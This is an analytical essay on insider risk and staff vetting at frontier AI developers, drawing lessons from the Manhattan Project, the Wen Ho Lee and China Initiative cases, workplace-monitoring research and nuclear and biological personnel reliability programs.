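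The best-known stories about compartmentalizing information come from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they invented better methods, worked nights and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman had also taken charge of the group, so knowing the purpose of the work can't account for all of the ninefold increase in speed.

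He also described a more dangerous case, in which workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing material in ways that could have started a nuclear reaction. Secrecy rules had kept them from learning why the quantity mattered, and a visiting physicist noticed the danger. An AI developer's compartments are less restrictive, since people inside one of OpenAI's tents know what they are working on. But a safety team outside the tent could still miss a hazard because it hasn't been told enough to recognize it.

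Los Alamos also shows the risk of openness. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, held regular meetings at which scientists discussed problems across divisions, against the wishes of army officers who wanted stricter separation. One of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments would have limited what he knew, but they probably wouldn't have protected the most important secret, the design, because he worked on it himself.

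Secrecy can also slow later work. During the Second World War, the US government put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view but also reduced and delayed the inventions that built on them. His evidence concerns secrecy between organizations. Inside a company, the loss depends on how often one team's results would have helped another, which managers can estimate only if someone is allowed to see both teams' work.

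### The weapons laboratories after Wen Ho Lee

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American computer scientist whom officials suspected of giving nuclear secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, on 59 charges. Lee had copied nuclear weapons codes onto portable tapes, a serious breach, but prosecutors never charged him with passing them to anyone. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized for how the government had held him.

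Congress and the Energy Department responded to the affair with polygraph tests, limits on foreign visitors and harsher penalties for security violations. Some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories. In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos found that two computer drives with nuclear weapons data were missing from a vault. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell the Energy Department, and the drives later turned up behind a photocopier.

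Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed that incident, warned that demoralization at Los Alamos threatened both its research and its ability to protect secrets. The case suggests that harsh security measures can weaken security, because someone who fears prosecution may search quietly for a lost drive before admitting it is missing. But the case doesn't prove this, because a wildfire had forced the laboratory to evacuate that month, which explains at least part of the delay, and nobody measured how often staff reported mistakes before and after the crackdown.

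Weapons laboratories, like frontier AI developers, hold secrets that a foreign state wants and depend on scarce scientists. But weapons scientists accept security clearances when they take the job, and few other employers can use their skills. An unhappy AI researcher can join a rival within weeks, taking whatever she remembers. A developer that damages morale to protect its research secrets could lose more of them through departing staff.

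### Scientists of Chinese descent

The best measurements of how suspicion affects research come from American universities. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. In practice it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). The initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen of them. The department dropped the name in early 2022, saying that people believed the initiative unfairly portrayed those of Chinese origin as disloyal (Physics World, *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*).

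The published version of *Caught in the Crossfire* drew on a survey and the affiliations listed in more than 200 million papers. Xie, Lin and colleagues found that the number of scientists returning to China rose steadily. A brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University center that studies the Chinese economy, says departures of China-born scientists rose 75% after the initiative began, with two-thirds of those who left moving to China. Of the about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent who answered the survey, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had considered leaving the United States, and 45% avoided applying for federal grants.

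The survey probably overstates the average level of fear, since frightened people had more reason to answer it. According to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), 86% of respondents also found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier, but the pandemic had closed borders during that period. The evidence of departures is stronger because it comes from publication records, though better jobs in China may explain some of them.

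*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) came closest to isolating the effect of investigations. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. Jia and colleagues compared how output changed after 2018 for 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China and 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to collect them, so the estimated effect is the extra fall among scientists with ties to China.

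That group's medical publications fell by only 2.1% relative to the others, but citations to them fell by 10.1%. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. Losses were larger for scientists of Asian heritage and in fields that relied more on NIH money and on collaboration with China. Part of the fall in citations may reflect lost readers in China rather than worse research. The two groups had been on similar trends before the investigations, which makes a causal reading fairly convincing even though this was not a randomized experiment.

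Most of the fall in citations must have come from scientists whom nobody investigated. The disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, equal to about 0.6% of the group with ties to China. Even if all 214 had stopped publishing, that would explain only a small part of the fall. In interviews with Jia and colleagues, 12 scientists described lost funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects with Chinese institutions.

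Whether the investigations were worth this harm depends on what they prevented. In his editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued that the initiative had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early. That record would not include any theft the initiative deterred. NIH director Monica Bertagnolli, quoted in *Pandora's Box*, acknowledged that government actions against China had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

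A university scientist under federal investigation faces a different threat from an engineer whose employer reads her logs, and the university scientists also lost collaborations that an AI company would not have allowed in the first place. But fear probably spreads through a group in the same way in both settings. AI developers employ many researchers born in China, and a few badly handled cases could lead the rest to expect suspicion, apply elsewhere or stop asking for access they need.

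### Weak security and positive incentives

Weak security also harms staff. Engineers at ByteDance spent months searching for the cause of the faults that the company blamed on its intern, some in shifts around the clock. A leak from a widely shared file puts everyone who opened it under suspicion. Employees who worry about foreign governments may resent a company that leaves years of their work exposed.

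Some OpenAI employees asked for more security over several years. They argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, according to AsiaOne. They also complained about the shared code repository, which a company can fix by restricting access. The Straits Times describes emails from two employees who wanted closer monitoring of AI models during tests. Neither group asked the company to read employees' messages, so a developer can't cite their complaints as support for doing so.

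Another way to reduce insider risk is to give employees fewer reasons to do harm. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute call such measures positive incentives. They include fair pay decisions, help with personal problems and managers who respond to complaints. In 2016 the team surveyed about two dozen organizations with insider threat programs. Organizations whose employees seemed to feel more supported reported less insider misbehavior.

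This is a correlation in a very small sample. Organizations with fewer incidents may be more pleasant to work for, and the security staff who answered may have guessed how supported their colleagues felt. A field study published by Jerald Greenberg in 1990 gives the idea stronger support. It covered factories that had temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft rose much less at the plant where managers explained the cut fully and showed regret than at the plant where they announced it curtly.

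Thiel and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. They varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored people who felt fairly treated cheated less than those who didn't. Fair treatment would not stop an infiltrator who joined in order to steal, or an employee acting under a threat to his family.

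### Which features of monitoring reduce harm

A narrow purpose probably improves how employees feel about monitoring, but the evidence is weak. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 analysis, monitoring with no stated purpose had a correlation of −0.27 with work attitudes, compared with 0.05 for monitoring for safety or administration. Each figure comes from only three samples, and the confidence interval for the −0.27 runs from −0.59 to 0.05. Stress was about the same for every purpose they could compare. Siegel and colleagues also compared purposes and found the differences too uncertain to interpret. Both teams compared the purposes employees were given, without examining whether employers kept to them. An insider risk team that promised not to share its logs for performance reviews would soon lose any benefit of that promise if it passed them to managers for that use.

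The evidence for giving staff notice is stronger. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly assigned workers in an online labor market to surveillance or none, and varied whether they explained the decision by citing the worker's past productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on average, but output fell when workers got no such explanation for its presence or removal. Scientific American, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports a drop of nearly 20% among top performers who were allowed to switch the software off but weren't told why. Output held up when those workers were told they had earned the freedom, so the missing explanation seems to have caused the drop, though the magazine takes it as a sign that monitoring had some benefit.

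Explaining monitoring doesn't always make it acceptable. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites research in which job candidates thought less of a company with heavy monitoring, even when it gave the usual justifications. Telling staff about monitoring may also cause some of the silence described above, since people censor themselves only over monitoring they know about. Keeping it secret only postpones that problem, because staff will probably find out when the company first uses it against someone. A developer can tell employees what kinds of data it collects, why, and for how long it keeps them, without revealing the thresholds that trigger an alert.

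Limiting who sees the data may help too. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) asked 886 people to respond to workplace scenarios (*How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring*, FAU, 2025). Participants expected a greater invasion of privacy and more anxiety about being judged when managers could see the data. Reactions to an imagined workplace are only a rough guide to reactions in a real one. Still, an investigator who needs to know whether a manager told an engineer to move some files can ask him without showing him her logs.

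The right to appeal has the least direct evidence, since none of these studies tested it. In experiments on legal disputes in the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people thought a procedure was fairer when they could present their side, even if they lost. The practical case for appeal is stronger than the psychological one. When most of the people a system flags are innocent, an employee who can see the allegation and answer it may correct a mistake that would otherwise get her fired.

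A developer could test these features on its own staff by introducing a new notice or appeal process in half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing the teams' bug reports, safety concerns and anonymous stress surveys six months later. Thefts are too rare for such a comparison, but bugs and concerns are common enough to count. However, a fall in reported concerns after a company begins monitoring could mean that staff have become more afraid to report them. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital teams in the 1990s, the better-led ones had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report mistakes.

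## Personnel reliability programs in nuclear and biological work

Many organizations that handle nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens run a personnel reliability program, which certifies people for this work, keeps observing them, and removes them if doubts arise. The US military has run one since the early 1960s and has decades of experience that AI developers lack. Some security experts now want developers to adopt parts of its program.

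### What reliability means

A reliable person does a dangerous job correctly and safely, even on bad days. Reliability differs from loyalty, which is allegiance to an employer or a country; from competence, which is skill at the work; and from suitability, which is whether someone's character and history fit them for a kind of job. A loyal and skilled weapons technician may be unreliable for three weeks while taking a strong painkiller for a back injury. A careful spy may look more reliable than most colleagues by being sober, punctual and good at the job.

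The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) requires candidates to have technical proficiency, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Someone can therefore lose certification over a drug habit, a lie on a form or a painful divorce. The Department of Defense (2012) told its staff that removal is not a punishment and does not necessarily count against a person in other work.

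### How the US military certifies people

An Air Force unit classes a nuclear warhead technician's post as "critical" because it combines access to weapons with the knowledge to misuse them. A crane operator who moves weapons without that knowledge holds a "controlled" post, and a cook on the same base needs no certification. Officials must keep the number of certified posts to the minimum the mission requires and review the list every year.

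Under the nuclear weapons Personnel Reliability Program, a certifying official, often the unit's commander, checks that a technician is eligible for a Top Secret clearance and has had a background investigation within the past five years. Trained medical staff read his health records and tell the official about anything that may affect his reliability. The official reads his personnel file and interviews him in person, and the technician takes drug tests. People in certain nuclear command posts also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

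Observation continues for as long as a person holds the post. An official must frequently observe the person's behavior and work, and everyone in the program must report anything about themselves or a colleague that might affect reliability, including debts, arrests, heavy drinking and new prescriptions. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

If the technician hurts his back and starts taking an opioid, the official can suspend him for up to three months, then extend the suspension three months at a time, up to a total of one year. Commanders don't learn everything that doctors know. For example, if a certified woman confidentially reports a sexual assault, the doctor can recommend suspending her without revealing the assault.

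Lasting removal, called decertification, involves two officials. The certifying official gives the technician written reasons within 15 working days, and a separate reviewing official examines the case and may ask him to explain. He can return only if the cause no longer exists and the head of his service or agency approves. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

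These protections are weaker than they look. Someone can be removed because an official has lost confidence in them, and a poor attitude counts as a warning sign. Nobody outside the department has to review the decision. The military can defend this because a technician removed by mistake can do other work, whereas an unreliable one who stays will continue to handle warheads. An AI researcher barred from every sensitive project, however, might have no job left.

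### The two-person rule

In the late 1950s, American planners worried that one disturbed or disloyal officer could set off a nuclear weapon. Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied the danger in 1958, and around that time the Air Force began requiring two people for work on nuclear weapons. Each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or forbidden step and must be able to see what the other is doing. Designers of Minuteman missile launch centers placed the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both.

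The two-person rule depends on certification, so two people with only interim certification, whose background checks are unfinished, may not work as a pair. AI developers borrow the idea for two-party control of model weights but usually don't have the second person watch the first, so a colleague who approves a request on a screen doesn't see what the engineer does next.

Requiring two people to act together can also fail if both are coerced or if they conspire. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites and other industries. At Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, two managers had to act together to open the vault, so thieves seized both men's families to force them to cooperate and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part, but he was acquitted. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards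 conspired to assassinate her. About 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite involved more than one insider.

### The Energy Department and civilian plants

The US Department of Energy, whose sites design and build nuclear weapons, merged two older programs into its Human Reliability Program in 2004. Each year, supervisors, medical staff, managers and security officials review each participant, who also has an interview with a psychologist and at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test. A supervisor who sees a safety or security concern must immediately take the person off sensitive work. Someone who loses certification can ask for a hearing before an official from a separate appeals office, which gives staff more protection than the military's internal review. The department applies the two-person rule to work on nuclear explosives and some nuclear materials.

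The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets lighter rules for civilian nuclear plants. Before workers can enter protected areas without an escort, the operator verifies their identity and employment history, checks their credit and criminal records, and gives them a psychological test. Each year the operator runs enough random drug and alcohol tests to cover half the workforce, and it trains staff to report worrying behavior. It can suspend a worker's access while it investigates a concern, and workers who lose access can ask for a review by managers who took no part in the decision. Most work at a civilian reactor does not require two people.

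### How many people the military removes

At the end of 2016 the military's personnel reliability program covered 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for the US Congress. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy had 3,880, and the rest were in the Marine Corps and the Army. Another 36,464 Air Force security staff met a separate standard for carrying weapons.

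The program was much larger in the mid-1970s, when it covered almost 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 a year, or roughly 4%. The services still report removals by cause to the Pentagon every year, but recent totals do not appear to be public.

The 4% removal rate is much better evidence that the program finds impaired people than that it finds disloyal ones. Drug abuse was among the most common reasons for removal in the 1970s. Even if five of the 5,000 people removed each year would otherwise have stolen or damaged a weapon, the other 99.9% would not have. Removing many of them was probably still sensible, because an intoxicated technician can cause a nuclear accident without intending any harm.

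### Scandals among the missile crews

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests. The officers had all passed the reliability screening and had a duty to report one another. Investigators discovered the cheating during a drug inquiry and eventually implicated nearly 100 officers, around half of the base's launch crews. Nine commanders lost their posts. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed their careers depended on perfect scores.

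Two years later, investigators found LSD use among airmen who guarded missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The nuclear reliability rules exclude anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. But the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its routine drug tests in 2006, so officials had little chance of enforcing the exclusion unless someone told them about the drug use.

The 2014 scandals led to two reviews of the nuclear forces. Reviewers found the reliability programs too complex, and GAO reports that frequent, intrusive inspections had led units to focus more on preparing for inspectors than on whether their people were reliable. Inspectors have since put less weight on auditing records and more on asking staff how they would handle a case. An AI developer that measured its program by completed forms could easily make the same mistake.

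### Lessons from insider failures

Six of Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons warn managers not to assume that their own staff are loyal, that background checks solve the insider problem, that colleagues will report warning signs, that insiders never conspire, that any single safeguard is enough, or that people follow the rules. The other four tell them to take grievances seriously, remember that insiders know the defenses, guard against bad judgment as well as malice, and prepare for prevention to fail.

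Background checks fail partly because people change. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear site before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Staff also learn where and when security is weak. At another Russian institute, Bunn saw two radiation detectors outside a vault. Staff switched off the more sensitive one on Thursdays because radiation released by a neighboring building triggered it.

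The most detailed case, which concerns reporting, is that of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009 after years of openly defending suicide bombers. Removing him would have been long and awkward, and he was about to transfer to another base anyway. His formal evaluations were all positive, while the detailed files were kept locally and destroyed at each move. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim colleague would look discriminatory. Two FBI-led offices each thought the other was watching his emails to an extremist preacher.

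Civilian plants have had the same problem. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels", and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported him, though the rules required them to. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed a plant, and he had no access to the most sensitive areas.

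Because Bunn and Sagan selected failures, their cases can't show how often the same habits do no harm. The cases are more useful as a list of things to test, such as whether a worrying report reaches someone who can act on it.

### The sabotage at Doel 4

In August 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 liters of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The turbine was heavily damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically and stayed offline for more than four months. No radiation escaped, because the turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant. Investigators suspected an insider, but no culprit has been publicly identified.

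A contractor with clearance to work at Doel had left for Syria in 2012 to join jihadist fighters, well before the sabotage, and no connection between the two is known. The operator added cameras and stopped people from entering some areas alone. Those measures would hinder a saboteur with any motive, while a stricter background check would help only if the culprit's past contained something to find.

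### Bruce Ivins and Jack Teixeira

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A 2011 scientific review found that laboratory analysis alone could not establish the spores' source. Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion and think Ivins wanted to revive interest in anthrax defense, his own field, rather than to kill many people.

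Bruce Ivins should not have had access to anthrax, whether or not he sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had reportedly told a therapist in 2000 that he had planned to poison a young woman. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his records with a court's permission and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. It also found that the Army could have discovered this history, because he had authorized officials to see his medical records. The Army did not restrict his laboratory access until late 2007. Most people with a history of mental illness are no danger, so his reported plan to poison someone should have mattered far more than any diagnosis.

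Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Colleagues had seen warning signs at work, such as his taking notes on intelligence he had no need to read. Supervisors told him to stop, but he was caught looking at such material again. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in the unit had deliberately withheld information from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. If they had reported everything they knew, the leaks might have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

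A coworker might never have learned what Ivins told his therapist, so catching him depended on a medical reviewer reading the records and acting on them, whereas a phone call would have been enough to catch Teixeira. Both men had passed screening. So had the people accused in several major American espionage and terrorism cases, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Teixeira's case, like that of the missing drives at Los Alamos, also suggests that harsh responses can discourage reporting.

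### Why the biosecurity board said no

After the FBI named Ivins, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to improve the reliability of researchers who work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it regulates as severe threats. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a formal national reliability program.

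The board argued that the rules were already much stricter than in 2001. Anyone who needed unescorted access had to pass a federal check for crimes, terrorist links and other disqualifying facts. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed, which the board took as a sign that institutions were screening out unsuitable people beforehand. The low failure rate could equally mean that the check missed unsuitable people. Ivins kept his access for several years after the new rules took effect.

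The board's stronger argument was that little evidence supported the extra tests. Psychological tests could detect major disorders but were very unlikely to identify someone with malevolent intent. A credit check might reveal debt, but graduate students and tenured professors have such different finances that the board called credit checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability. The board also could not find an objective way to use such information to decide whether someone was reliable.

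A program designed for warheads also fits biology poorly. Most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist could obtain some of them without entering a laboratory. A scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so an inventory is far less useful than a count of bombs. Most of the research is unclassified, and much of it takes place at universities. The board feared that heavy vetting would drive talented researchers into other fields or abroad, weakening the country's defenses against disease. The vetting might also increase insider risk by isolating those who stayed.

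The board thought engaged leaders and close-knit teams were a better defense. That is plausible, but its evidence was mostly the opinion of people it had consulted, many of whom would have been subject to a national program. It therefore accepted weaker evidence for leadership than it required for psychological testing. It also gave its advice without a briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, the case that had prompted the question.

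Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* reports a general lack of support for the two-person rule. The board later suggested that laboratories consider the rule and video monitoring only after assessing the risks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*. In a high-containment laboratory, the rule exposes a second person to infection, and that person may be unable to tell by looking which clear liquid is in a tube.

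President Obama ordered a review of the rules in 2010, and regulators created a top tier of the most dangerous agents in 2012. The board had recommended either dividing or shortening the list. Laboratories that hold top-tier agents now have to assess people's suitability before giving them access, keep assessing them afterward, and provide ways for staff to report concerns about themselves or a colleague. The rules require these main elements of a reliability program, but each institution designs its own process rather than having to adopt the military's version.

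### Whether AI companies should copy these programs

The argument for copying these programs has three premises: the stakes are similar, the programs work, and conditions at an AI company are similar enough for them to work there too.

At most, some jobs at AI developers carry stakes similar to those in nuclear and biological work. A nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a day, while no one is known to have died because an insider stole a model. That could change as models become more capable. The case for certifying staff is strongest for the few people who can copy a leading model's weights or switch off the controls around them, and it doesn't extend to employees such as a designer who works on the company's website.

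It is unproven that the nuclear personnel reliability program prevents insider incidents. No American insider is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon or set one off without authority. The program may be part of the reason, but so may locks, guards, launch codes and the two-person rule. The absence of such incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if an unscreened force would have had one every 50 years on average, there would still be about a 30% chance of none in 60 years.

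Removing impaired people is the benefit of personnel reliability programs with the best evidence, but it matters less at an AI developer. A technician who is drunk while moving a warhead may cause an accident within seconds. If an engineer writes bad code after a sleepless night, a colleague can usually catch it in review the next day.

Conditions differ most.

| | US military nuclear program | US pathogen laboratories | Frontier AI developer |
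|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 10,603 certified in 2016, plus 36,464 Air Force security staff under another standard | Thousands of people across a few hundred institutions | Often thousands of staff, of whom perhaps dozens need to read weights |
| Form of the asset | Objects that guards can count | Organisms that grow from a small sample and mostly occur in nature | Files that people can copy and methods they can remember |
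| Legal authority | Military orders, clearances and access to health records | A federal check required by law, plus each institution's own assessment | Mainly employment contracts, within privacy, disability and discrimination law |
| Job mobility | Service members can't simply quit | Scientists can switch to a less regulated organism | Engineers can join a rival within weeks |
| Foreign staff | Very few, because posts require a clearance | Allowed, with exclusions for some nationalities | Many, including in senior research jobs |
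| Publication | Mostly classified | Mostly open | Mixed: companies publish some work and keep their best methods secret |

An AI developer therefore resembles a pathogen laboratory more than a missile base. AI developers also rely on cloud companies and other suppliers, while the Department of Defense fills nuclear posts with its own military and civilian staff unless it decides contractors are necessary.

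Private AI developers also have much less legal power to screen staff than the military does. The military can read service members' health records without their consent. American disability law limits the medical questions a private employer can ask, and federal law stops most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. The polygraph restriction matters little to a developer because polygraphs are poor at identifying spies.

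Some features of these programs need no special authority, and the most promising of them is temporary removal without blame. Suppose Ruth Pell, the invented engineer, tells the security team that a stranger has offered to pay her debts in return for a small favor. The company could suspend her access to model weights, give her other work at full pay, and restore her access when the danger has passed. If she expected to lose her job instead, she might say nothing and do the favor.

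### Proposals to vet AI staff

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting government background checks for AI staff who handle weights, training data, sensitive code or new methods. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research helped rank possible security measures. Enhanced checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance.

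The government could extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs. It could also run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Investigators might examine finances, foreign contacts, drug use and social media, and a person's level of vetting would determine what they could access. Companies would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly. A clearance would also let companies receive classified warnings about spies who target their staff, whether or not vetting can predict betrayal.

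Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary commercial checks can't identify people vulnerable to blackmail or coercion, but that the government's "whole person" approach can assess this vulnerability. NSABB examined much the same approach in 2009 and found that judging how such vulnerabilities translate into a security risk was "inexact at best". A deeper investigation would collect more facts about a candidate, but nobody has shown that it would identify many more future thieves.

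They also cite Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, as having stolen secrets for the benefit of China, but a judge has since acquitted him of economic espionage, which weakens the example. Ding negotiated with a Chinese startup while working at Google, so a check at hiring would probably have missed it. A later check might have found the contact if he had disclosed it or investigators had known where to look.

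The proposal also warns that overly restrictive vetting could slow research, leave too much work to a few cleared people and make companies less attractive to talented staff. Clearances often take months, during which a candidate can accept another offer. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or software for monitoring AI agents. These ties bear more directly on their recommendations for testing and audits than on those for vetting.

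Foreign researchers are the hardest group to vet fairly. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that risk-based vetting would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. This approach is appealing because it can focus on the access a job gives and on specific facts about a person. A Canadian with permission to copy weights might then face closer checks than a Chinese researcher who studies public data.

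Nationality alone would be a very weak test. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, 1,500 of them foreign nationals, and five harmful insiders. Even if foreign staff were three times as likely as Americans to be harmful, only about one in 530 foreign staff would be. Excluding all of them would remove 1,500 people and still leave about two harmful insiders among the Americans. The threefold figure is invented, and there are too few known cases to estimate the real ratio.

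Bunn and Sagan recount that, before Indira Gandhi's death, officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter because she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, but she refused. Excluding the guards from her inner security might have saved her life, but it would also have treated every loyal Sikh guard as a suspect. Suspicion of one ethnic group has already driven researchers away from American universities. American law also restricts hiring decisions based on national origin or citizenship, with exceptions for some government work.

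Risk-based vetting can still burden foreign staff more. An American investigator can easily check a degree from Ohio but may get no reliable answer from police in another country, and a candidate with family there will have more foreign contacts to explain. If the company treats missing records as a warning sign, it will indirectly count nationality against candidates. It could instead give researchers with missing records narrower access at first and widen it as colleagues get to know their work, though that may also feel like suspicion.

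Identity checks are easier to justify than predictions about character because whether applicants are who they claim to be is a factual question, and the checks can apply to everyone, whatever their nationality. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States, and Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities. A developer can measure how well the checks work by paying testers to apply under invented names and counting how many receive an offer.
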